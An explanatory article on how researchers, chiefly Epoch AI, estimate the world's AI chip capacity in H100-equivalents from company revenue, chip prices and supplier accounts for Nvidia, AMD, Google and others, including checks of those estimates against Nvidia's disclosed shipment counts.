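# Global AI chip compute and memory bandwidth since 2022: how the totals are estimated and how fast they grow

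## What does it mean to add up the world's AI chips?

Global AI compute is the combined capacity of the specialised processors that companies use to train and run artificial-intelligence models. Nvidia's chips provide most of that capacity, and chips designed by Google, Amazon, AMD and several Chinese companies provide most of the rest. No government or industry body publishes a count, so the published totals are estimates. Most come from the research group Epoch AI, which works them out from company accounts, chip prices, public statements and analysts' reports. According to *AI Chip Sales*, the group's public database, counting chips matters because their quantity, and how fast it grows, helps determine how much research the field can do and how many models it can train and deploy.

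### Operations and bandwidth

Today's AI models are large collections of numbers called weights. Running a model is mostly matrix multiplication, which here means multiplying grids of weights by grids of input data, as Peake notes in *AI Chip Architectures*. An ordinary computer's central processor suits varied tasks, while an AI accelerator, or AI chip, uses most of its silicon for simple multiplications and additions, done thousands at a time. According to figures Peake quotes, Google's first accelerator, the original Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), ran neural networks with 29 times the throughput and 80 times the energy efficiency of a central processor. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs, after the graphics chips they descend from.

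Designers rate a chip's arithmetic speed in operations per second, where an operation is one multiplication or addition. Nvidia's H100, the reference chip for most global totals, has a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers.

A chip's performance depends on its memory bandwidth as well as its arithmetic speed. A model's weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory mounted beside the processor, and must move to the processor before it can multiply them. Memory bandwidth is the maximum rate of that transfer, about 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s) on an H100. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls operations "only half the story" for this reason.

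Suppose a model has 50 billion weights, each stored in one byte, so it fills 50 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. To write one token (a word or piece of a word) for a single user, the chip has to read all 50 gigabytes, which takes about 15 milliseconds. The arithmetic requires roughly two operations per weight, or 100 billion in all, which takes 0.05 milliseconds at peak speed. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99 percent of the time. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the investment firm Wing VC, gives a matching figure of one or two operations per byte loaded when a chip serves few users at once.

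Serving many users together helps, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for everyone. In this example, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights at about 300 users, ignoring the working data that each conversation also keeps in memory. Training and processing a long prompt both run many tokens through the weights at once, so arithmetic is more often the limit there.

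Two chips can have the same arithmetic speed but different memory bandwidth. The H200, which Nvidia began selling in 2024, has the same arithmetic rating as the H100 but more and faster memory (141 gigabytes). The world's AI chips therefore have separate totals for operations per second and memory bandwidth, and the two can grow at different rates. From Nvidia's A100 of 2020 to its Rubin generation, low-precision arithmetic speed per chip rose at least 56-fold and bandwidth 11-fold, according to Wing VC, though some of the rise in arithmetic speed probably comes from the move to shorter number formats.

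### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in speed that researchers convert them to a common unit before adding them. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e):

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

A "dense" rating counts every multiplication in the matrix. Chipmakers often advertise a higher figure that applies when many of the entries are zero and the hardware can skip them. An A100 counts as 624 ÷ 1,979, or about 0.32, of an H100. Epoch AI chose the H100 as the reference because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because a reference chip is easier to grasp than a raw rate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives the total at the database's launch as more than 15 million H100e, which as a raw rate would be about 3 × 10²² operations per second.

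The conversions below follow Epoch AI's figures. Several come from dividing capacity by units in the quarterly records of Epoch AI's *AI chip production*.

| Chip | Designer | Released | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 2020 | 0.32 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 2022 | 1.00 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 2023 | 0.20 |
| Siyuan 590 | Cambricon | 2023 | 0.26 |
| MI300X | AMD | 2023 | 1.32 |
| H20 | Nvidia, for China | 2024 | 0.15 |
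| TPU v6e | Google | 2024 | 0.93 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 2024 | 0.67 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 2024 | 2.5 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2025 | 2.3 |

The B200 figure is for the version in Nvidia's GB200 systems, which is rated about 10 percent higher than the standalone chip. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses the GB200 specification for all B200s because Nvidia sells most of them in those systems.

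Because these ratios differ so much, the number of chips is nearly useless as a measure of capacity. One million TPU v5e chips equal 200,000 H100e, while one million B200s equal 2.5 million, more than twelve times as much. In Epoch AI's January 2026 records, Google received about 416,000 TPU v5e chips in the first quarter of 2024, and Nvidia sold about 551,000 H100s and H200s. These TPUs amounted to three-quarters of the Nvidia chips by number but 15 percent by capacity.

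An error about which chips a company bought can therefore matter more than an error about how many it bought. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about when Google switched from one TPU version to the next and about the profit margin of Google's supplier. The changes raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5 percent and their estimated capacity by 36 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

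The total depends on what counts as one chip. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put shipments of the company's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, at 6 million GPUs. He was counting dies, the individual pieces of processor silicon, and each Blackwell package contains two. You et al. count packages, which gives 3 million.

The choice of 8-bit numbers affects the total because chips do arithmetic faster on numbers stored in fewer bits. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Developers have learned that models tolerate less precise numbers, and the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI chose 8 because it believes companies now widely use 8-bit formats to run models and the major laboratories also use them for training.

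For most chips, another number format would give nearly the same ratio, because the chip and the H100 both run at half speed when the numbers are twice as long. The Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, is an exception. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a reported 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 0.26 H100e. Other reports list 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with about 990 trillion for the H100, which would make it 0.35 H100e. The 8-bit measure also leaves out any extra speed the newest chips reach at 4 bits.

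All these ratios come from specification sheets, and Epoch AI itself calls H100e an imperfect proxy. A peak rating assumes that a chip's arithmetic units are never idle, but in real use they wait for memory, other chips and software. The resulting shortfall varies by chip and task, so it does not cancel out when one chip's rating is divided by another's. It also depends on how the owner sets up the chips. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes an Nvidia arrangement that gets more work out of hardware with the same ratings by using one group of chips for the arithmetic-heavy part of answering a request and another for the memory-heavy part. Growth rates also depend on the measure used. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares that figure, which is for running AI agents, with 2.6× for 8-bit operations.

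### Sales and stock

A total also needs a period or a date. Quarterly sales are the capacity of the chips sold or delivered in three months. Cumulative sales add up every quarter since the count began. The installed stock is the capacity running in data centres on a given day. It should be smaller than cumulative sales for the same chips, because some chips are still waiting for a building or a power connection and others have failed or been retired.

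Epoch AI's headline total is cumulative sales. The group tries to count chips that are delivered and ready for installation, whether or not they have been switched on, and it does not subtract retired chips. It argues that growth makes old chips a small part of the total, which holds as long as growth stays fast. If cumulative sales multiply by 2.5 each year, for example, chips sold in the last two years make up 84 percent of the total.

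Researchers state growth either as a multiple per year or as a doubling time. For a quantity that grows g times a year at a constant rate,

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. At that rate, sales double about every 9.1 months (12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 2.5).

Confusing flow with stock can make flat sales look like growth. If a company sells one million chips every quarter, its quarterly sales are flat, but its cumulative sales rise from one million at the end of the first quarter to five million a year later. Any cumulative count that starts from zero has a high growth rate at first. A growth rate for cumulative sales since 2022 can differ a good deal from one for quarterly sales since 2024, even if both are right.

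### Who counts, and from when

Epoch AI released its database on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The database covered Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei at launch, and Epoch has since added Cambricon. The estimates go back to 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others, mainly because there is little evidence for earlier years.

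The January 2026 records include Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from the first quarter of 2024, when they together account for about 25% of all the capacity sold. These companies had sold AI chips before then, so some of the apparent jump between 2023 and 2024 comes from counting more companies. A growth rate that begins in 2024 avoids this problem.

Epoch AI says the large chip designers it tracks account for the large majority of global capacity. Its totals exclude smaller designers such as Cerebras, whose very large chips now run models for OpenAI. They also exclude Nvidia's gaming cards, its car chips and the L40, a lower-grade data-centre GPU whose sales Epoch AI rounds down to zero because it lacks information about them.

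Outsiders have to estimate because the companies seldom publish the data needed to count their chips. Nvidia reports revenue every quarter but only occasionally reports chip numbers. AMD reports its AI chips and ordinary server processors as one business. Google and Amazon have mostly put the chips they design into their own data centres, so there are no sales figures to start from. Each company's chips require a different estimation method, so the estimates vary in quality. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures.

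Epoch AI's 90% intervals, the ranges it thinks have a 90% chance of containing the true value, typically extend a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. Revisions can be larger. In early 2026, You and colleagues estimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. After Amazon disclosed a figure, Epoch AI cut its estimate in March to about 1.4 million, well below that range.

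Before the database existed, people pieced together totals themselves. A forum post from late 2024 estimated how much capacity the largest American companies would have at the end of that year. It divided Nvidia's 2024 data-centre revenue, about $110 billion, by an assumed revenue of roughly $25,000 per H100-equivalent, which gave about 4 million H100-equivalents. It then used customers' shares of Nvidia's revenue, and Meta's statement that it would have 600,000 H100-equivalents, to estimate that Microsoft would have 750,000 to 900,000. It put Google at 1 to 1.5 million, including its TPUs.

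That post used different exchange rates from the table above. The author counted a B200 as 2.2 H100s for training and an H100 as about 2.25 A100s, while the specification sheets give 2.5 and 3.2. After finishing, the author found an Epoch AI estimate for 2024 that mostly agreed. As the author pointed out, the two had probably used much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weak support for either number.

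## How are Nvidia and AMD shipments worked out from revenue?

Nvidia and AMD sell their chips to other companies, so dividing their chip revenue by the price per chip gives the number sold. However, neither company regularly publishes revenue by chip model, and official prices are rare. According to Epoch AI, the last flagship Nvidia AI product with a list price may have been a server with eight A100s, which cost $199,000 in 2020.

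For each chip model and each quarter, Epoch AI calculates

chips sold = compute revenue × hardware share × the model's share of that revenue ÷ average selling price

The average selling price is the company's average revenue per chip across all customers, after discounts. Nvidia's compute revenue is the only one of the four inputs taken directly from published accounts.

### From Nvidia's accounts to a chip count

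Nvidia reports revenue for its data-centre business, which includes all its mainstream AI chips but not its gaming or car chips. It divides that revenue into compute (chips and the servers around them) and networking (the switches, cables and other parts that connect chips). Epoch AI uses the compute figure and mostly ignores networking. In Nvidia's fiscal year 2025, which ended on 26 January 2025, compute brought in $102.3 billion of the $115.3 billion total. Nvidia gave no explicit breakdown for 2022, so Epoch AI assumes that compute was 75 percent of that year's total.

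Nvidia's compute revenue includes software and cloud services, which brought in about $2 billion in 2024, so Epoch AI deducts between 1 and 5 percent. A deduction of 3 percent leaves $99.2 billion of hardware revenue for fiscal 2025. The estimate probably misses few chips used in Nvidia's cloud business, because that business runs mostly on capacity that Nvidia rents back from Oracle and smaller cloud companies.

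Epoch AI then splits the $99.2 billion by chip model, mainly using what Nvidia's executives told investors. They reported $11 billion in revenue from the new Blackwell chips in the last quarter of the fiscal year, or about 11 percent of the year's compute revenue. China provided about 13 percent of revenue, which Epoch AI assigns to the H20, the slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. That leaves about 76 percent for the H100 and H200. Epoch AI counts these two together because Nvidia has never reported them separately. Combining them affects the memory bandwidth estimate more than the compute estimate.

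The H100 and H200 therefore brought in about $75.4 billion. Dividing that by Epoch AI's central price for them in 2024, about $28,200, gives 2.67 million chips. The quarterly records that Epoch AI generated in January 2026 also add up to 2.67 million for calendar 2024. This match confirms only that the steps above reproduce the model, since both totals depend on the same revenue, mix and price.

The H20 allows a slightly better check. Thirteen percent of $99.2 billion, divided by a price of $12,200, is 1.06 million chips. Epoch AI's records show fewer, 963,000 for calendar 2024, mostly because H20 sales began in February 2024 and the fiscal year includes January 2025. Analysts cited by Reuters separately estimated that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024, for more than $12 billion.

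Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about a month after calendar quarters do, so Epoch AI divides each fiscal quarter's sales between calendar periods by assuming they were the same every day. In the first Blackwell quarter, revenue of $11 billion, less 3 percent for software and cloud, works out to about 287,000 chips at $37,200 each. Of the quarter's 91 days, 65 fell in 2024, so the method assigns about 205,000 chips to 2024, close to the 201,000 in the records. But Blackwell sales were just starting and probably rose during the quarter, so some of those chips belong in early 2025. The assumption has little effect on annual totals but a larger one on growth between quarters around a product launch.

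The mix of chips sold can change abruptly. Nvidia said that Blackwell made up nearly 70 percent of data-centre compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025 and that the transition was nearly complete, but sales of the older H100 and H200 rose the next quarter. Executives sometimes disclose a product's revenue directly. TrendForce reported that in late 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, put H20 sales for the quarter at $50 million, which is equivalent to about 4,000 chips.

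Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. For the second quarter of 2024, this gives an estimate of 649,000 H100s and H200s, with a 90% interval of 552,000 to 762,000.

### What does a chip cost?

Price is the least certain input to the Nvidia estimate. Epoch AI sets a low and a high price for each chip and uses their geometric mean (the square root of their product) as the central value.

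| Chip | Sales in | Price range | Central price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H100 | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | $30,700 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | $28,200 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $25,600 |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| B200 (in GB200 systems) | 2024–2025 | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 |
| B300 (in GB300 systems) | 2025 | $38,000–49,000 | $43,200 |

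Estimates of the H100's price come from press reports and analysts, and they don't all cover the same product. In March 2024 CNBC wrote that analysts generally put the price at $25,000 to $40,000, without specifying whether that was for a bare chip or for one chip's share of a server. In September 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Financial Times that Nvidia was selling H100s for $20,000 to $23,000 after recent price cuts. Public listings for complete servers came to about $35,000 per chip.

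Epoch AI's price range for 2024 is higher than most reports from late that year, partly because of the H200. The H200 has 61 gigabytes more memory than the H100, which costs Nvidia about $1,000 more at $10 to $20 per gigabyte. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 percent, so if it applied the same margin to the extra memory, it would charge about $4,000 more per chip.

The other main reason is that Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers. The price of a server also covers processors, power supplies and casing, so revenue per AI chip is higher than the price of the chip alone. According to one cost breakdown, a server with eight H100s, including some networking parts, sells for about 38 percent more than the eight chips. But most buyers get their servers from firms such as Dell and Supermicro, which buy the chips from Nvidia and add the rest. A 2023 estimate put Nvidia's own H100 servers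 at 20 percent of its data-centre revenue. Based on those two figures, the extra parts would be only about 5.5 percent of that revenue.

That share may have risen since. Converge Digest, covering Nvidia's results in late 2025, described a move from shipping components to shipping full data-centre systems. Most Blackwell chips go into the NVL72, a rack that holds 72 of them along with ordinary processors and a lot of networking equipment. SemiAnalysis estimated that a GB200 rack cost $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per Blackwell chip. The bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip.

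Networking equipment in the rack counts towards Nvidia's networking revenue, so Epoch AI subtracts it from the rack's price. Networking was 18 percent of data-centre revenue in one 2025 quarter, which Epoch AI treats as a rough upper limit for networking's share of the price. Removing the full 18 percent from SemiAnalysis's figures leaves about $36,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI settled on $35,000 to $40,000, then widened the range to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

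Epoch AI could instead have estimated the price of a standalone B200 by adding Nvidia's usual margin to the chip's production cost of about $6,400. This gives only $25,000 to $32,000. Epoch AI trusts this method less because nobody outside Nvidia knows the margin on a particular chip. Huang also said in March 2024 that the chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000.

Epoch AI estimates the B300's price by adding 10 to 20 percent to the B200's. The newer chip has roughly 100 gigabytes more memory, worth about $6,000 at Nvidia's margin. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million per GB300 rack, but it is a small buyer of AI hardware, and the largest cloud companies probably pay less.

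A 10 percent error in price causes an error of about 10 percent in the chip count. If the H100 and H200 sold for an average of $31,000 in 2024, the $75.4 billion in revenue came from 2.43 million chips, 240,000 fewer than the central estimate. If the average was $25,400, it came from 2.97 million chips, 300,000 more than the estimate. Price errors also don't average out over time as random noise would, because a price that is too low for the whole year inflates the count in all four quarters.

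An error in the product mix has a different effect, because a dollar of revenue represents much more computing capacity for some chips than for others. At the central prices, Nvidia took in about $28,000 per H100e from H100s, $15,000 from B200s, and $81,000 from H20s, because the H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed. Moving $1 billion of estimated revenue from H100s to B200s therefore lowers the number of chips by about 9,000 but raises capacity by about 32,000 H100e.

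### Checking the model against Huang's figures

In a keynote in Washington on 28 October 2025, Huang disclosed how many chips Nvidia had shipped outside China. He said it had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, for total revenue of $100 billion. He also gave a figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, which is 3 million chips because he counted each chip's two dies separately. Nvidia's fiscal quarter had ended two days earlier, so his figures cover almost exactly the same period as Epoch AI's revenue data.

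The explanation was in small print on Huang's slide: "Blackwell and Rubin are 2 GPUs per chip" (Rubin is the next generation). News reports often left it out. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) gives 6 million Blackwell units and an expected 20 million for the new generation, compared with 4 million Hoppers. If the 20 million are also dies, at two per chip, the increase over Hopper is 2.5-fold in chips rather than fivefold.

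The table compares Huang's figures, with Blackwell converted to chips, with Epoch AI's model. The last row counts a Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100e.

| Shipped through October 2025 | Huang | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Total chips | 7.0 million | 6.8 million | −2% |
| Total capacity (H100e) | 11.5 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

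The model's total chip count is nearly right partly because it counts too many of the slower chip and too few of the faster one. These errors cancel less well in total capacity, because each faster chip adds more capacity than a slower one.

The Hopper row is also a weaker test than it looks, because Epoch AI used Huang's figure when it set its prices. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its code had used higher Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. With the intended prices, the model estimated more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the cumulative count almost back to its level before the correction.

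Epoch AI's split of Nvidia's accounts also gives a higher Hopper revenue than Huang did, about $126 billion rather than $100 billion. At the $25,000 per chip that Huang's figures imply, $126 billion would mean about 5 million chips, too many to round to his 4 million. A price closer to $30,000 would give 4.2 million. Some of the extra revenue could have come from server parts, software or the L40, a lower-grade chip that Epoch AI leaves out, though one analyst forecast L40 sales of only $2 billion to $3 billion in 2023. Huang may also have rounded the revenue heavily.

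Epoch AI did not adjust its Blackwell estimate to match Huang's count, so the estimate's 15 percent shortfall from that count is more informative. Rounding can't explain the shortfall, because the model's 2.54 million chips contain 5.1 million dies, which a chief executive describing sales to investors would be more likely to round to 5 million than to 6 million.

Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. Moving about $8.5 billion from Hopper to Blackwell would bring Hopper down to 4.0 million, the figure Huang gave, but would raise Blackwell only to about 2.75 million. For Blackwell to reach 3 million, its prices would also have to be about 8 percent lower than Epoch AI assumed. That is plausible because Epoch AI prices every Blackwell chip as part of a GB200 or GB300 system, while standalone chips are somewhat cheaper and the less powerful B100 is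 cheaper still. If Nvidia sold many B100s, its capacity would be below the 11.5 million H100e in the table. Epoch AI has not resolved the difference.

Huang's keynote figures aren't precise enough to settle it. Zuhair reported in *NVIDIA's CEO “Misspoke” About $500 Billion Revenue From Blackwell + Rubin* that Nvidia's finance team had to correct another number from the event, a $500 billion revenue forecast, and that the true figure was lower. At an earlier event, in March 2025, Huang's slides put Blackwell sales to the four largest US cloud providers at more than 3.6 million GPUs so far that year, according to Manufacturing Dive. That figure probably counted orders rather than deliveries. Even if those GPUs were dies, at two per chip, they amount to 1.8 million chips, while Epoch AI's model has about 720,000 delivered to all customers by the end of that month.

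### Nvidia since October 2025

As of July 2026, Epoch AI's documentation used Nvidia revenue only through October 2025. In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110 percent from a year earlier and more than in fiscal 2023 and 2024 combined.

secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) breaks this revenue down by type of customer: $60.1 billion from hyperscalers, the largest data-centre owners, and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. That helps with the question of who owns the chips, but the revenue model needs the split between compute and networking. Compute was between 82 and 89 percent of the total in fiscal 2024, fiscal 2025 and the first nine months of fiscal 2026. The same shares would put compute revenue at $88 billion to $96 billion for the latest quarter.

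If Nvidia had sold only B300s at their 2025 price, that would be about 2.0 to 2.1 million chips in three months. The real number could be quite different, because the first racks of Rubin chips shipped during the quarter and a revenue model needs a new price and share for them. China complicates the estimate less than it did, since Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumes no data-centre compute revenue from there.

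### AMD has one more unknown

AMD reports combined revenue for its Instinct AI chips and EPYC server processors, so the first step of the Nvidia calculation has to be an estimate for AMD. AMD said that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, and that quarterly revenue from the MI300, the main Instinct line, first passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Epoch AI estimates the other quarters so that the year adds up to about $5 billion.

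| Quarter | AMD data-centre revenue | Estimated Instinct share | Instinct revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | $2.34 billion | 30% | $0.7 billion |
| Q2 2024 | $2.83 billion | 36% | $1.0 billion |
| Q3 2024 | $3.55 billion | 42% | $1.5 billion |
| Q4 2024 | $3.86 billion | 47% | $1.8 billion |
| Q1 2025 | $3.67 billion | 35–45% | $1.3–1.7 billion |
| Q2 2025 | $3.24 billion | 25–40% | $0.8–1.3 billion |
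| Q3 2025 | $4.34 billion | 40–53% | $1.7–2.4 billion |

No such annual total constrains the 2025 figures. Epoch AI lowered the Instinct share for the first half of the year because demand for the MI325X was weak and new US export rules in April blocked a chip that AMD had designed for China. AMD took an $800 million charge over the blocked chip. The share recovers in the third quarter, when AMD began selling its MI350 series in volume. Epoch AI's documentation gives two ranges for that quarter, 40 to 53 percent in its table and 35 to 50 percent in the text, which suggests that the estimate is imprecise.

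From there the method is the same as for Nvidia. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's records list about 94,000 MI300X chips, AMD's competitor to the H100. At $12,500 each, they account for $1.18 billion, or 78 percent of the quarter's Instinct revenue. The records also list 44,000 MI300As, a version for scientific supercomputers, at $6,700 each. A few thousand older MI250Xs make up the remainder.

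The MI300A's price comes from the cost of El Capitan, a US supercomputer that contains about 44,500 of the chips. The estimates of MI300A sales over time are less convincing. According to Epoch AI's documentation, most of El Capitan's chips arrived in the second and third quarters of 2024 and sales declined afterwards, but the January 2026 records show the highest MI300A sales in the fourth quarter, at 52,000.

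AMD's prices also vary more between customers. Microsoft reportedly pays about $10,000 for an MI300X, while Epoch AI's range extends to $15,000. For the MI325X the range is $10,000 to $20,000, because AMD may have given its largest customers steep discounts when demand was weak. Because revenue, product mix and price are all uncertain, the intervals for some chips are very wide. Epoch AI's estimate for the MI325X in the third quarter of 2025 is 20,000 chips, with a 90% interval of 8,000 to 36,000. The top of that interval is 4.5 times the bottom, compared with only about 1.4 times for Nvidia's B200 in the same quarter.

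These errors have a limited effect on the global total because AMD is much smaller than Nvidia. Epoch AI's 2024 records contain about 480,000 AMD chips with a capacity of 547,000 H100e, compared to 3.3 million H100e for Nvidia. If Instinct revenue that year was 20 percent higher than assumed, the two companies' combined capacity would rise by less than 3 percent.

AMD still combined Instinct and EPYC revenue in its results for the third quarter of 2026. Data-centre revenue rose 97 percent to a record $8.5 billion, according to Kovar (2026) in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*. 박 (2026), in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"*, reported that Instinct and EPYC each had record revenue but gave no figure for either.

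AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had both more than doubled. If she meant EPYC processors, Instinct revenue must have grown by less than the 97 percent for the two together. Starting from Epoch AI's range for the third quarter of 2025, EPYC revenue would be at least $3.9 billion to $5.3 billion, which leaves a rough upper limit of $3.3 billion to $4.7 billion for Instinct. A higher 2025 estimate for Instinct raises this limit.

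A change in how AMD sells its chips could make the next estimates harder. In late 2026 the company is increasing production of Helios, a rack that combines its new MI455X AI chips with EPYC processors, so AMD's revenue per AI chip will include more server equipment, as Nvidia's already does.

AMD has also granted some customers warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a set price. 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026) reports that their effect on the accounts was a main topic of AMD's November 2026 call with analysts. Companies normally deduct the value of such incentives from revenue, so dividing the reduced revenue by a chip's full price would underestimate the number of chips shipped.

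## How are Google, Amazon and Chinese chips counted?

There are no sales figures for the chips that Google and Amazon keep for themselves, so estimators use the accounts of Google's supplier and evidence about Amazon's data centres. They rely on analysts' counts for Huawei. Cambricon is the only one of the four companies that publishes enough for estimators to work from its own accounts.

### Google: working back from Broadcom's revenue

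Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs. The chip company Broadcom does the physical design, orders the chips from the manufacturer TSMC and sells them to Google. Epoch AI therefore starts from Broadcom's revenue:

TPUs shipped = Broadcom's AI chip revenue × custom-chip share × Google's share ÷ price per TPU

Broadcom reports its AI chip revenue every quarter, but the figure combines custom accelerators with networking chips. Its executives have said that custom accelerators make up 65 to 70 percent. AI chip revenue was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024, so custom accelerators brought in about $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Google and Meta were the main customers. Meta spent about $987 million with Broadcom that year, which it disclosed because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Subtracting Meta's spending leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

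Epoch AI's estimate of Google's share of the custom chips may be too low, because some of the Meta spending it subtracts may have gone on networking chips. Or it may be too high, because Epoch AI deducts nothing for ByteDance. Counterpoint Research wrote in 2025 that Broadcom's three existing custom-chip customers were believed to be Google, Meta and ByteDance.

For fiscal 2025, Epoch AI takes 65 percent of $20 billion, which is $13 billion, and assigns about 90 percent of that to Google, or roughly $12 billion. Other analysts' estimates range from $11 billion to $13 billion. Google's total capital spending rose by about 75 percent that year, and increasing the 2024 figure by the same percentage gives $12 billion to $13 billion. This is only a loose check, because spending on TPUs may not grow at the same rate as spending on buildings and Nvidia chips.

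The price is harder to estimate. Epoch AI first adds up what a TPU costs Broadcom to make. The main parts are the processor die, the high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's advanced packaging, which joins them. Power components, the circuit board, assembly and testing make up the rest. Epoch AI then adds Broadcom's gross margin, which is the share of the price left after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

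A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60 percent margin, because the production cost is the other 40 percent of the price. The same chip sells for $2,000 at a 50 percent margin and about $2,860 at 65 percent.

Epoch AI estimates the margin at 50 to 65 percent, based mostly on hints from Broadcom. In early 2024 Tan said that custom chips could earn margins similar to the whole company's, then about 75 percent. During 2025 Broadcom said custom chip margins were lower than that, and the bank UBS estimated 55 percent. In early 2026 Tan rejected a suggestion of 45 to 50 percent and said margins would be fairly consistent with the rest of the chip business, which suggests 60 to 65 percent.

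The table gives the resulting prices. The last column divides the median price by each chip's H100e rating.

| TPU version | Production cost | Price to Google | Median price | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 | $13,600 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 | $12,900 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 | $4,400 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 | $5,200 |

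Outside price estimates differ most for the v7, also called Ironwood. One analyst put its price at $13,000 and The Information reported $12,000, but a semiconductor research firm estimated only $8,000. That firm's prices for the three older chips are close to Epoch AI's. If the v7 costs about $5,050 to make, the middle of Epoch AI's range, Broadcom's margin at $8,000 would be 37 percent, well below the level Tan had already rejected as too low. The $8,000 estimate therefore looks too low unless the chip costs much less to make than Epoch AI estimates. The price affects the chip count substantially, since $1 billion buys 125,000 chips at $8,000 each but only 83,000 at $12,000.

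Epoch AI also has to estimate which TPU versions Google bought each quarter. The mix strongly affects total capacity because a dollar spent on v6e chips bought about three times as much computing capacity as a dollar spent on v5e chips (last column of the table). Google says little about its mix, so the estimates rely heavily on conversations with TPU experts and analysts. They told Epoch AI that Broadcom's production lines switch quickly from one version to the next, while Nvidia and AMD sell old and new chips side by side for several quarters. Chips for running models (v5e, v6e) and chips for training them (v5p, v7) follow separate sequences that overlap.

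The quick switch from v5e to v6e explains most of the January 2026 revision, which raised TPU capacity far more than the number of chips. In Epoch AI's revised records from that month, Google received about 2.19 million TPUs in calendar 2024, with a capacity of 728,000 H100e. The v6e arrived late in the year and made up 10 percent of the chips but 27 percent of the capacity. At the median prices, the year's TPUs cost $7.9 billion, a little above the $7 billion to $7.5 billion for fiscal 2024. This is expected because Broadcom's fiscal year ends about two months before the calendar year does and sales were rising.

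### Selling TPUs to other companies

Until 2026, Google bought every TPU from Broadcom for its own data centres. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in December 2025 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, named the AI developer Anthropic as the customer that had ordered $10 billion worth of TPUs. SemiAnalysis wrote that Anthropic had committed to more than one million of the chips, buying about 400,000 directly and renting about 600,000 through Google Cloud.

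The rented chips don't change the method, because Google still buys them. Google's share of Broadcom's revenue no longer covers the TPUs that Anthropic buys directly, so an estimator now has to add Anthropic's purchases to Google's. Epoch AI (2026) attributed every TPU to Google in its estimates of who owns the world's chips, but planned to revisit that choice.

Anthropic also probably pays a higher price than Google. If the $10 billion order and the 400,000 chips are the same purchase, Anthropic is paying about $25,000 per TPU, twice the $12,000 that Google pays in Epoch AI's model. Anthropic's price may include racks and other equipment, or a higher margin. Dividing $10 billion by Google's price would give 833,000 chips, more than double the reported number. Epoch AI said that once outside sales began, its TPU cost figures would reflect the average price paid by all customers.

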